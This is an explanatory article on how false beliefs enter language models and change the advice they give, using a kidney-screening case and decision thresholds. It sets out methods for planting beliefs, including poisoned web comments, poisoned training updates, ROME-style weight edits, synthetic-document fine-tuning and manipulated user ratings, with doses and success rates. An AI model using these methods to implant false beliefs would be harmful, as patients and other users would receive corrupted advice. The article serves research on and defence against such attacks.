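# How Changes in a Language Model's Beliefs Carry Over into the Advice It Gives

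## What it means for a model to believe something and to advise on it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text a user supplies. People ask these programs for advice about their health, money and legal position, and the advice depends partly on what the model treats as true. This can change when a developer trains the model further or a user shows it a document that contradicts what it learned. The change may affect only a single fact, or it may also alter what the model recommends to people who never ask about that fact.

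In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models short profiles of people from a US national health survey and asked about chronic kidney disease, a lasting loss of kidney function. One profile describes a 70-year-old man with no high blood pressure, diabetes or history of heart disease. He does not smoke, gets some exercise, and has a body mass index of 24.4. In one prompt, Smolin and Wilder asked for the probability that he has the disease. In another, they asked only whether to recommend screening him. In a further version of the second prompt, they added that missing a real case is twice as bad as testing a healthy man.

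A model cannot look up a settled answer on whether adults without symptoms should have routine kidney screening. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that issues screening advice, concluded in 2012 that there was too little evidence to weigh the benefits and harms. *Screening for Chronic Kidney Disease* (2014), which summarises that conclusion for family doctors, adds that no generally accepted tool exists for assessing a person's risk. USPSTF's web page now marks its *Chronic Kidney Disease* recommendation as out of date and under revision. So a model that answers has to estimate the probability of disease and weigh the benefits and harms itself, unless the user provides these judgments.

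### Weights, context and the person who decides

The model draws on two stores of information, its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. Researchers call what the weights hold parametric knowledge, or parametric memory. The context is all the text the model has when it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and any saved memory. The 70-year-old's age and body mass index are in the context. His profile does not mention that kidney disease becomes more common with age, so a model that takes this into account gets it from its weights.

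A change to the weights affects every conversation with that model, while a change to the context lasts only as long as the text stays there. For this reason, Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model from an instance of it, which is the model together with a particular text. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning came before them, so a model's own earlier words, which are also part of its context, affect its estimates.

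A model's weights and its context can conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) separates this conflict from two others: passages in the context may contradict each other, and the weights may hold inconsistent versions of a fact, which show up as different answers to differently worded questions. Augenstein (2026) points out in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore the context when it conflicts with the weights. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) links this to how strongly training encoded the fact, as measured by the fact's popularity. A Llama model followed the conflicting context 84.6% of the time for weakly encoded facts and 53.8% of the time for strongly encoded ones.

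Augenstein's group found that doctored passages more easily overturned a model's knowledge of facts that never change than its knowledge of facts that change regularly. A fact's changeability also predicted the outcome better than its popularity did. These results fit badly with the idea that firm knowledge resists contradiction and shaky knowledge gives way. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) examines another influence, the authority that the text attributes to a claim. Nobody has a simple rule for predicting whether a model will follow its context or its memory.

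A decision-support system is software that helps a person make a decision, and a language model may be only one part of it. The system usually also includes retrieval, which fetches documents and places them in the model's context, and standing instructions from whoever runs it, such as a clinic's policy on when to screen. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) applies the term to a wide range of tools, from automatic reminders to diagnostic support. US law exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

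That condition is easier to meet for information in the context than for information in the weights. A doctor can open a guideline that the system retrieved and check whether it supports the advice, but she has no comparable way to inspect an assumption in the weights that the model never writes out.

### Three signs of belief

The clearest evidence of what a model believes is its stated belief, the answer it gives when asked directly about a claim. In the kidney case, this is the probability it reports. The model's choices are also evidence. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, gave models tasks in which every available action implied a stance. Booking a vegan restaurant, for instance, counted as support for veganism. A third kind of evidence is the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.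 Researchers read these with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property, such as whether the model represents a claim as true.

These signs often agree, but not reliably. In Geng and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in 24.9% of cases after debates with another model, and its choice of action in 40.0%. GPT-5's stated positions changed more than its actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for the diagnosis itself. The diagnoses contained information about the patients' true condition that the reported probabilities lacked, although the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

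A model's behaviour can also conflict with the information in its internal activity. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had the open model gpt-oss-20b move through a small text maze, where it had to collect a key and pass a locked door. They estimated how much value each move lost compared with the best move available, given the position that probes had read from the model's activity. Even on the steps where every probe was right, the average loss was 0.514 when the model had to move at once and 0.288 when it could reason first. The unit is the researchers' own, and their estimate of what the model valued was rough (it predicted only 45.2% of unseen moves after reasoning), so the exact figures deserve little weight. The paper also describes three failures in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into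 it. Three selected examples can't establish how common this is, but they do show that a model can have a piece of information available, and even report it, yet still act against it.

A model playing a role can give answers that don't match its internal representation of truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes models that took on historical characters. Prompts, examples and light fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) made the models answer in character but hardly changed that representation. More thorough character training began to change it, most clearly in the larger model. An odd answer to a direct question may therefore come from role-play rather than belief.

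A model's choices are the sign of belief closest to any harm its advice might do, because a recommendation is itself a choice. The other signs may help explain a bad recommendation or predict one before anyone receives it.

### The disputed word

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this counts as belief. Smolin and Wilder adopt an interpretationist view from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman. It holds that a system has beliefs and desires if assuming that it has them and is rational predicts its actions well enough. On this view, a model's answers to the kidney prompts are direct evidence of its beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder test statistically whether a single degree of belief accounts for its answers to many of these prompts.

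Others look for beliefs in the model's internal representations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four criteria that a representation must meet before it is useful to call it a belief. One is that the model must actually use the representation, a criterion that the maze-walker's knowledge of the wall has trouble meeting. They accept that possibly nothing in a language model meets all four. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but they call the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that even if such states exist, the usual experiments may not track them.

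Part of the difficulty is specific to chatbots. If a person says the ice is safe but walks around the pond, her action shows that she doesn't believe it. A model that is only conversing can't reveal its beliefs this way, because everything it does is more text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point and also notes that the content of a belief can be vague. Someone who believes she left her keycard at home may have no belief about which room it is in. Similarly, a model may treat kidney disease as rare in healthy-looking people without having a definite belief about how rare it is or which people this covers.

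Studying advice does not require settling these disputes. Here, "belief" means what a model treats as true or likely, as far as an observer can infer it from the model's answers, choices or internal activity, with no claim about consciousness. A belief shift is a change in such a belief between two versions of a model, or before and after the model reads something. Carry-over is a change in advice that a belief shift causes. That causal link is hard to establish because further training might give a model a false belief about kidneys and also make it more cautious about recommending anything, and the caution alone could change its advice.

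### When a changed belief changes the advice

Suppose that a needless test costs 1 and a missed case costs 2, in whatever unit suits, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. If the adviser recommends the test, it is needless with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is 1 − *p*. If the adviser recommends against it, the expected cost is 2*p*. Testing is the better choice when

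2*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/3.

This value of *p* is the decision threshold, the probability above which an adviser recommends acting. If a missed case is *r* times as bad as a needless test, the same steps give a threshold of 1/(1 + *r*). Medicine has used the idea since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer introduced it for treatment decisions. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. With *B* = 2 and *H* = 1, the threshold is again one third.

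If the model's estimate of the probability that the patient is ill rises from 0.30 to 0.36, it crosses the threshold, and the advice changes from not testing to testing. If the estimate instead rises from 0.05 to 0.25, it is five times as high, but the model still advises against testing. The effect of a shift in belief on the advice depends on where the threshold is, as well as on the size of the shift. If a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test, the threshold falls to 0.20. The rise from 0.30 to 0.36 then leaves the advice unchanged, and the rise from 0.05 to 0.25 reverses it.

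Doctors apply the same reasoning to tests. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, a test is worth ordering only if its result is likely to change what they do. Thresholds differ widely between conditions. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is not very probable, with suspected lung cancer, where a doctor wants to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy. If a model slightly underestimates the probability of every illness, which patients it could harm depends on where each threshold lies. For any one decision, the number of patients affected depends on how many are close to the threshold. If a model's estimates all rise by 0.06 and the threshold is one third, the advice changes only for patients whose estimates were between about 0.27 and 0.33.

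The threshold can move as well. When the decision concerns a treatment, Djulbegovic and colleagues' version for a patient who weighs benefits and harms equally comes to

threshold = *H* / (*R* × *M*),

where *H* is now the harm the treatment does, *R* is the share of bad outcomes it prevents, and *M* is the risk of a bad outcome for an untreated patient who has the disease. These too are things a model can be wrong about. Take *H* = 0.02, *R* = 0.5 and *M* = 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.20. If false text persuades the model that the drug works half as well, *R* drops to 0.25 and the threshold doubles to 0.40. A patient with a 30% chance of having the disease loses the recommendation to treat, although the model's estimate for that patient has not moved at all. Someone who checked only that estimate would find nothing wrong.

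Real models do not apply such a rule exactly. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models came close to acting on a sharp threshold, while weaker models' choices followed their estimates loosely. In a weaker model, moving the estimate across the threshold may only make one recommendation somewhat more frequent.

The man of 70 illustrates the whole path. Suppose that further training on false documents (the source of the shift) makes a model believe that kidney disease hardly ever occurs without diabetes or high blood pressure. The belief may spread to related beliefs and tasks. The model's estimate for this man falls from 0.36 to 0.30, and it may also give less weight to his blood results. With the threshold at one third, its recommendation changes from testing to not testing. The last step is the person's decision. If his doctor orders the test anyway, the false belief has changed the advice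 but not whether he is tested.

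## How training puts a false belief into a model

During pre-training, a language model processes billions or trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts its weights to make each token more probable given the tokens before it. Most of this text comes from the web, and pre-training has no step that checks whether a sentence is true. If enough text claims that kidney disease hardly ever occurs without diabetes or high blood pressure, training makes that claim more probable, just as it would a correct one. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations and ratings of its answers.

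### Errors nobody meant to plant

A model can acquire false beliefs without an attacker. Its training text stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and its weights keep reflecting the world as that text described it. Outdated claims can also stay online. Articles that repeat the US panel's 2012 statement on kidney screening, for example, will remain on the web after the panel replaces it.

While preparing an experiment for *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) picked surprising events from after the cutoff of Llama 3.3 70B, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and wrote false versions in which the events had not happened. The unmodified model already leaned towards the false versions, because continuity looks more plausible than sudden change. It declined to answer in about half of the open-ended tests, citing its cutoff, and answered anyway in the rest.

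Common misconceptions enter the same way. Earlier research reviewed by Slocum and colleagues suggests that when training texts disagree, a model's choice between claims is influenced by how often each one appears and how trustworthy its sources look. Frequency gives a popular error an advantage over a correction that few people repeat. It is hard to measure how much text such an error needs, because nobody controls the mix of true and false statements on the web, but researchers do control the mix in experiments where they deliberately poison the training data.

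### Poisoned pre-training text

Data poisoning means placing false or harmful text where it will enter a model's training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pre-training models from scratch. The models had between 604 million and 7 billion weights, and each learned from 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues' attack on beliefs needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the topic. Most of the attacks in their study were backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only when a trigger phrase appears. For the attack on beliefs, the researchers wrote short conversations in which a user compares two things and the assistant always favours the same one. Half of the 100 comparisons concerned products, such as two brands of printer. The other half concerned facts, and the assistant always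 got these wrong, for instance by saying that California is larger than Texas. The researchers then post-trained the models on clean data and tested them with held-back questions. The models poisoned with these conversations still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did.

The paper also gives a much lower figure, 0.001%, but it applies only to a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues did not test how little text would shift a belief. Although 0.1% is a small share, it comes to 100 million tokens, or at least a million for each comparison if they divided the text evenly.

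Zhang and colleagues think an outsider could place that much. They cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia shortly before someone copies it for training. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their training data, so an attacker could alter about 0.27% of the whole. That argument depends heavily on the dataset. In Dolma 3, a newer open collection, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

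Graf and colleagues therefore looked at comment sections, which exist all over the web. They did not post anything on real sites. Instead, they took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and replaced existing comments with planted ones. They then ran the pages through the software that prepares text for training. The chance that a planted comment reaches the final dataset is a product of three estimates:

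0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The first number is the share of pages with a comment section. The second is the share of comments that remain when software extracts plain text from the page, and the third is the share of those that pass the filters for form, language and quality. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they failed at the extraction step because the archived pages don't contain the advertisements' text. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. This rewriting removed cruder kinds of poison, but about two thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning.

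The 0.13% figure can't be compared directly with the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used, because Graf and colleagues counted documents rather than the amount of text. A planted comment averaged only 37.5 words. If the page around it runs to 750 words, the comment is a twentieth of the page, and the poisoned share of all text is closer to 0.007%. To reach even that share, an attacker would have to try to plant a comment on every page in the archive.

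Smaller shares of poisoned text can still have an effect, at least at first. Graf and colleagues included texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models' pre-training data. They then compared the probabilities the models gave to statements favouring each company. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the promoted company 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model of the same size. At 0.001%, the difference was still 11.2 points.

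Post-training on clean conversations removed most of the effect. The two differences fell to 2.6 and 2.3 points, which may be noise, since there were only 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect at the highest dose, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern with model size, and the beliefs they planted were still measurable after post-training. The two studies used different poisoned texts and different post-training data, so it is still unclear how much of a planted preference reaches the assistants people use.

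### Poisoned updates and sudden flips

Developers also keep finished models current by pre-training them further on newer text, which researchers call continual pre-training. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) poisoned this training in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. They paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible falsehood, such as that Marseille is the capital of France. They had the claims written up in formats such as news, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, and varied the share of texts that contained the false version.

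Their measure of belief compares the probabilities that a model gives to the two answers after the same question:

Δ = log *p*(true answer) − log *p*(false answer).

Δ is positive when the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. If it gives Paris a probability of 0.6 and Marseille 0.1, Δ is log 6, or about 1.8. When Δ falls below zero, the model has switched to the false belief.

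When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50%, they did so 27–33% of the time, and the rate passed 55% only when at least 90% of the texts were false. The paper's abstract reports that poisoning "50–100%" of the texts flipped over 55% of responses, which overstates the effect at 50%. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models mostly switched from the true answer to the false one.

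Preferences stayed stable for long stretches of training, then shifted quickly to the false answer. When all the text was false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps. The main text equates this with roughly 100,000 tokens, but the appendix gives 1,024 tokens per step, which makes it about a million. The measure could account for part of the suddenness, since a belief that weakens steadily still appears to flip when Δ crosses zero. That alone would not explain why many facts flipped at around the same time.

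True text seems to offer some protection against false text. A full run lasted 12,000 steps, or about 12 million tokens, so a model trained on 10% false text had read over a million tokens of false text by the end. That amount produced a visible shift when nothing contradicted it, but the models that also read true text rarely gave the false answer. The comparison is rough because training conditions change over a run, but it suggests that the ratio of true to false statements matters as well as the number of false ones.

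Training shifted beliefs about common, concrete facts more than beliefs about specialised ones. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* found the reverse for Llama, which better resisted a contradicting passage in the context when the fact was strongly encoded. A model that keeps a belief after reading a misleading document may therefore still lose it through misleading training.

Churina and colleagues also looked for the part of the network that makes the model prefer the false answer. Models compute their answers in successive layers, and the change was concentrated in the late ones. Copying the activity of a clean model into a single late layer restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases. This helped less when the false belief was stronger.

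Training also damaged the models in other ways. Early on, they gave fluent explanations for the false answers, for example that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, the explanations became repetitive and fragmented. Scores on a test of common sense also dropped sharply, far more than those of a matched control trained on the true statements, so the paper overstates how well overall performance held up. The training text covered only the chosen facts, whereas a real update would also include a lot of text on other subjects.

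### Knowledge editing

Poisoning changes a model through its training data. Someone with access to the weights can instead change them directly. Knowledge editing, which began as a way to update outdated facts with little compute, does this for one fact at a time. In *Position* (2025), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues sort the methods into three families. Memory-based methods leave the original weights alone and add a store of new facts for the model to use. Meta-learning methods train a second network to predict the weight changes that will produce the new answer. Locate-and-edit methods find the weights that seem to hold a fact and rewrite them.

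The best-known locate-and-edit method is ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It treats a fact as a link from a subject to an answer, for example from the Eiffel Tower to Paris. To find the link, the researchers disturb the model's activity for the subject's name until the right answer disappears, then restore the activity one piece at a time and watch which piece brings the answer back. ROME then changes a single matrix of weights, *W*, at the place this search points to. Let *k* be the activity that represents the subject, and *v* the output that would lead the model to the new answer. The edited matrix is

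*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ,

where *u* is a vector with *u*ᵀ*k* = 1. Multiplying both sides by *k* gives *W*′*k* = *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*) = *v*, so the subject now leads to the new answer. For another subject, with activity *k*₂, the output changes by (*v* − *Wk*) times *u*ᵀ*k*₂. ROME chooses *u* to keep that second factor small for other subjects. Where it isn't small, the edit disturbs facts that nobody meant to touch.

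An edit of this kind needs one example, while ordinary fine-tuning needs hundreds or thousands. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can change many facts together, takes almost 170 seconds to edit ten facts in a 7-billion-weight model. The meta-learning method MEND takes less than 7 seconds once its second network has been trained. After edits with ROME, GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, and 88.1% of the time when the researchers reworded the question. Youssef and colleagues conclude that editing is hard to detect and takes few resources.

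Malicious edits may not be hard to detect in newer models. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied ROME to Llama 3 8B and raised the rate at which it gave the planted answers from 22.0% to 99.1%. On questions that depend on the edited fact without asking for it, the rate reached only 58.4%. ROME scored 41.7% for leaving unrelated answers unchanged, and MEMIT did worse on all three measures with this model. An older method, Knowledge Neurons, preserved unrelated answers almost perfectly but failed to implant anything. Mao and colleagues describe malicious edits as hard to detect because general abilities survive, but given ROME's low score on unrelated answers, even a modest set of unrelated questions might reveal that something had changed.

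Editing also works better for a belief that pairs a subject with an answer, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome," than for a longer account of causes and consequences, such as how a disease develops. Slocum and colleagues tried to implant such accounts in Llama 3.3 70B with AlphaEdit, a 2025 method, by splitting each account into single-sentence edits. The model often learned one part of an account without the rest.

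### Synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning can teach a model a longer false account. Researchers train a finished model on thousands of machine-written documents that all treat the chosen claim as true. Safety researchers use the method to create models with a known false belief, or to replace dangerous knowledge with wrong information.

Slocum and colleagues begin by describing a world in which a false claim is true. One of their claims is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. The description gives background, reasons and consequences in several paragraphs, so that the documents based on it do not contradict each other. A language model then lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and proposes specific documents of each type. It writes these in full, then criticises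 and revises them.

The training set for one claim contains 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document starts with a tag that the model reads but does not learn to produce. Without the tags and the web pages, the trained model brings up the claim when answering unrelated questions. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the whole set as if it were more pre-training text, adjusting a small set of added weights. Writing the documents costs about $80 per claim with the model they mostly used, and $16 with a cheaper one.

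A model usually adopts the false belief after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents works nearly as well as writing new ones. Implausible claims need more variety. Cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, lowered belief in one implausible claim from 80% to 50%. The more plausible a model finds a claim before training, the more strongly it tends to believe it afterward. Across 24 claims, the probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions before training accounted for about 60% of the variation in belief on most tests.

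Slocum and colleagues then rewrote the documents to see which features mattered. Stating the claim more directly and removing contradictions strengthened the belief considerably, but making the documents look more realistic did little. Replacing invented experts with famous people and institutions made no difference, and neither did removing every sign of authority. Replacing technical language with plain words weakened the belief somewhat, though this also made the documents more generic. In this setting at least, the content of the documents affected the models' beliefs much more than the source did.

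The variety of the documents hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it strongly affected whether the model used the claim in other tasks. Direct questions alone may therefore not distinguish a model trained on paraphrases of one description from one trained on varied documents, even though the first is less likely to use the claim in other tasks.

### Documents that deny the claim

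If the source of a claim has little effect on whether a model believes it, a warning that the claim is false may also have little effect. *Negation Neglect* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning on documents that describe a claim and include warnings that it is false. Average belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. Without the warnings, it rose to 92.4%, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase.

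A warning may fail to stop a model from learning a false claim because training rewards the model for predicting every token, and most of a long document's tokens describe the claim in detail. Learning the claim helps the model predict all of those tokens, while learning that it is false helps with only a few. If that is right, a sentence that itself denies the claim, such as "cakes do not bake at 450°F", should do less to instill the false belief than a vivid description of baking at 450°F between two disclaimers. A correction should also work better if it gives the true temperature and what follows from it, because the model then has something else to learn.

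The result also matters for errors that nobody planted. Much of the text about false claims is written to refute them, and fact-checks usually repeat a claim at length before rejecting it. A developer who labels dubious documents as false but keeps them in the training data may be teaching the model the beliefs that the labels were meant to prevent. Removing or rewriting the documents would be safer. The result may not fully apply to pre-training, however, because the experiment used fine-tuning, and ordinary pre-training text also contains many documents that state the truth without mentioning the error.

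### Ratings from users

Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs up or down, and some developers train on these ratings. Researchers have often assumed that this training changes a model's tone and manners but not its knowledge. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on Zephyr-7B, an open model, using an invented animal called a wag.

After training on rated answers that the researchers wrote themselves, the model chose the invented facts in 97% of test questions. A normal user can't write the model's answers, so the researchers also simulated an attacker who could only send prompts and rate the answers. The prompts sometimes led the model to state the invented fact, and the attacker rated those answers up. The researchers then trained the model on 200 of these rated answers mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. The model's preference for the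 invented facts rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question that other users would later ask. The test questions didn't include the attacker's prompts, so the effect had spread beyond the conversations used in training.

The researchers also tested false financial news, which, unlike an invented animal, conflicts with true facts. They used four headlines, including a 9% fall in the S&P 500 in one day and an emergency interest-rate rise. With 1,000 poisoned ratings among 2,000 ordinary ones, the model's preference for the false headlines rose from about 27% to 85%. Mixing the same 1,000 with 10,000 ordinary ratings weakened the effect, but the preference still rose from 32% to 73%. The model's scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

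This small model was often wrong about the news before anyone interfered, with starting values of around 30%. The researchers attribute this to its tendency to make things up. They tested only one model and one training method, on a handful of claims. They also note that commercial providers may already filter ratings in ways they don't disclose.

### Comparing the routes

The routes differ most in what they require of the person who wants the belief changed.

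| Route | Access needed | Amount in the experiments | Closeness to real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned errors | None | Not measured | Happens in ordinary models |
| Poisoned pre-training | Ability to post or edit text on the web | About 0.5 to 100 million tokens in the larger models | Real pre-training, but small models and simulated web pages |
| Poisoned updates | Ability to get text into the update | About 1 million tokens for a first visible shift across 52 facts | Training text covered only the tested facts |
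| Knowledge editing | The weights, and a way to get others to use the edited model | One example per fact | An attacker could do the same to any open model |
| Synthetic documents | Ability to fine-tune the model | 1 to 5 million tokens per claim | Large finished model, usually one claim at a time |
| User ratings | An account, if the provider trains on ratings | 200 ratings in the first experiment | One small model, provider's filters unknown |

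Methods that require less access to the model generally give less control over the result. Someone who edits the weights can check the result at once and try again, while someone who leaves comments on web pages may wait months for the next model and can't know which comments the filters removed.

Percentages are a poor way to compare the amounts. The lowest dose that Graf and colleagues tested was 0.001%, which for their largest model comes to roughly 500,000 tokens about a single pair of companies. That is not far below what synthetic document fine-tuning needs for one claim. Graf and colleagues also cite a result that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a model of any size. That number may not be enough for a belief, because a model has read a lot of true text that contradicts a false claim about, for example, a common disease. No other text contradicts what a backdoor's documents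 teach, since the trigger phrase hardly occurs anywhere else.

Most of the experiments fine-tune a finished model, which probably makes planting a belief look easier than it would be for an outsider. In fine-tuning, the false text is concentrated and comes last, usually with no further training that might undo it. In pre-training, it is scattered among billions of other sentences, and post-training follows. Zhang and colleagues expect fine-tuning and pre-training to differ for such reasons, and even their own runs used only about 5% of the text in a full pre-training run. They suggest that developers plant harmless test cases in their large pre-training runs and check at the end which ones survived. Only developers can do this, and it would measure the risk in the models people use.

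## How far a trained-in belief reaches into related tasks and decisions

A model trained to say that kidney disease hardly ever occurs without diabetes or high blood pressure may still recommend the right test for a 70-year-old man who has neither. The false claim changes the recommendation only if the model uses it when considering his case, which training doesn't guarantee. Training makes certain text more probable, and a general statement about kidney disease is different text from a recommendation for one patient.

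### Related facts

Developers who edit a fact in a model usually want its consequences to change too. For example, a model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should direct people who want to see it to Italy. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects, and two early benchmarks test for them. MQuAKE (2023) contains multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine the edited fact with other facts. RippleEdits (2024) tests facts related to the edited one. Edits still fall short on such questions, as Mao and colleagues showed with ROME.

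An experiment by Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, suggests one reason. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on false capitals, such as London for France. When they asked only for the currency of France's capital, the model answered with the euro, but when they told it to name the capital first, it wrote "London" and then gave the pound sterling. They put 231 questions of this type to three such models. The answer matched the false city 63 times when the model had to name the capital first, and once when it didn't.

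The model can recall that France uses the euro without using its belief about the capital, so the false capital affects the answer only if the model relies on it. The experiment can't establish how often this happens. Only four of the prompts, about two countries, met stricter conditions, such as that a correctly trained model could answer the question both ways. But the same mechanism could affect advice. A model may have learned "screen people over 60" as a separate fact, in which case a false belief about who gets kidney disease won't change that recommendation. If the user asks it to estimate the patient's risk first, the false belief could change what it recommends.

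Related beliefs can also shift without the model writing out its reasoning, though unevenly. Linear probes showed this in two small Llama models fine-tuned on synthetic documents. In the 3-billion-parameter model, estimates for statements that the false claim made more likely rose along with the estimate for the claim itself. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this clearly happened for only one of three claims. The smaller model's estimates for unrelated statements also changed, so some of the wider shift was probably interference from the fine-tuning rather than inference from the false claim.

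### Practical tasks, consequences and rough estimates

Slocum and colleagues measured belief depth, their term for how closely an implanted belief behaves like knowledge from pre-training. They looked at whether a model uses the belief in related tasks, whether it keeps the belief when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true claims.

The 24 false claims fall into four groups, from most to least plausible. The first group describes events after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The second changes events from before the cutoff, for example by claiming that the golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV Golf tour in 2022. The third contains technical falsehoods that sound reasonable, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from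 the air. The fourth contradicts basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it weakens with the square.

Three tests measured how far each claim reached. For the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, they work like this:

- In a practical task, the model writes code for a smart oven or builds a web page with a sample recipe. It has to choose a temperature, but the request is about code or a page.
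- In a question about consequences, the model describes temperature-related safety rules for commercial bakeries. The question never mentions 450°F.
- In a rough estimate, the model works out what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so the false temperature should raise the figure.

The researchers compared three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B the claim: prompting, knowledge editing with AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive sets of standing instructions per claim, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to apply the claims in all three tests, with the main exception that the least plausible claims rarely affected practical tasks. Editing largely failed. Some beliefs affected answers on distantly related topics. For example, a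 model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The results for events after the cutoff are less informative because the unmodified model already leaned towards many of the false versions.

Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one better, and the researchers left out answers that fitted neither clearly. This can make a belief's reach look greater than it is. If 40 of 100 answers fit the false claim, 10 fit the true one and 50 could fit either, dropping the 50 gives a rate of 80%, although the false claim visibly shaped only 40% of the answers. The dropped answers matter to someone who wants advice, because the false belief hasn't clearly changed them. Slocum and colleagues present most of these results as charts and don't say in the main text how many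 answers they dropped.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, similar tests and counted every question. They also added the condition that an answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim without naming the prompt as its source in either its answer or its written reasoning. One false claim was that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and one task was to plan a trip to Canada's capital that suits its climate and altitude.

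By this standard, the unmodified model scored close to zero on every test when it had a claim only in its prompt. It often answered as if the claim were true, but it nearly always said where the claim came from. Models that were each fine-tuned on one claim used that claim as their own knowledge. So the finding that prompting reaches as far as training depends on how one scores the answers. When a model attributes a claim to "the information provided", the person receiving advice can check that source. A fine-tuned model gives no such warning and may also invent supporting details.

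Training a model on synthetic documents doesn't always change how it handles related tasks. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports the results of training models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis, which is the diagnosis of conditions that would never have harmed the patient. The training changed the models' sentiment when they were asked about these subjects directly, but not their behaviour on practical tasks or their answers to loosely related questions. Training on conversations that stated political views did affect a practical task, a test for gender bias.

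Differences in the kind of claim may explain part of this disagreement. A recipe has to contain a temperature, so a model that believes 450°F is correct can use that number directly. The belief that doctors overdiagnose doesn't settle whether to test a particular patient. To affect that decision, it would have to change how the model weighs many other things, and documents that never show the model doing so may not be enough to cause that change. The belief about kidney disease lies somewhere in between, since it implies a lower estimate for the 70-year-old man but doesn't state one.

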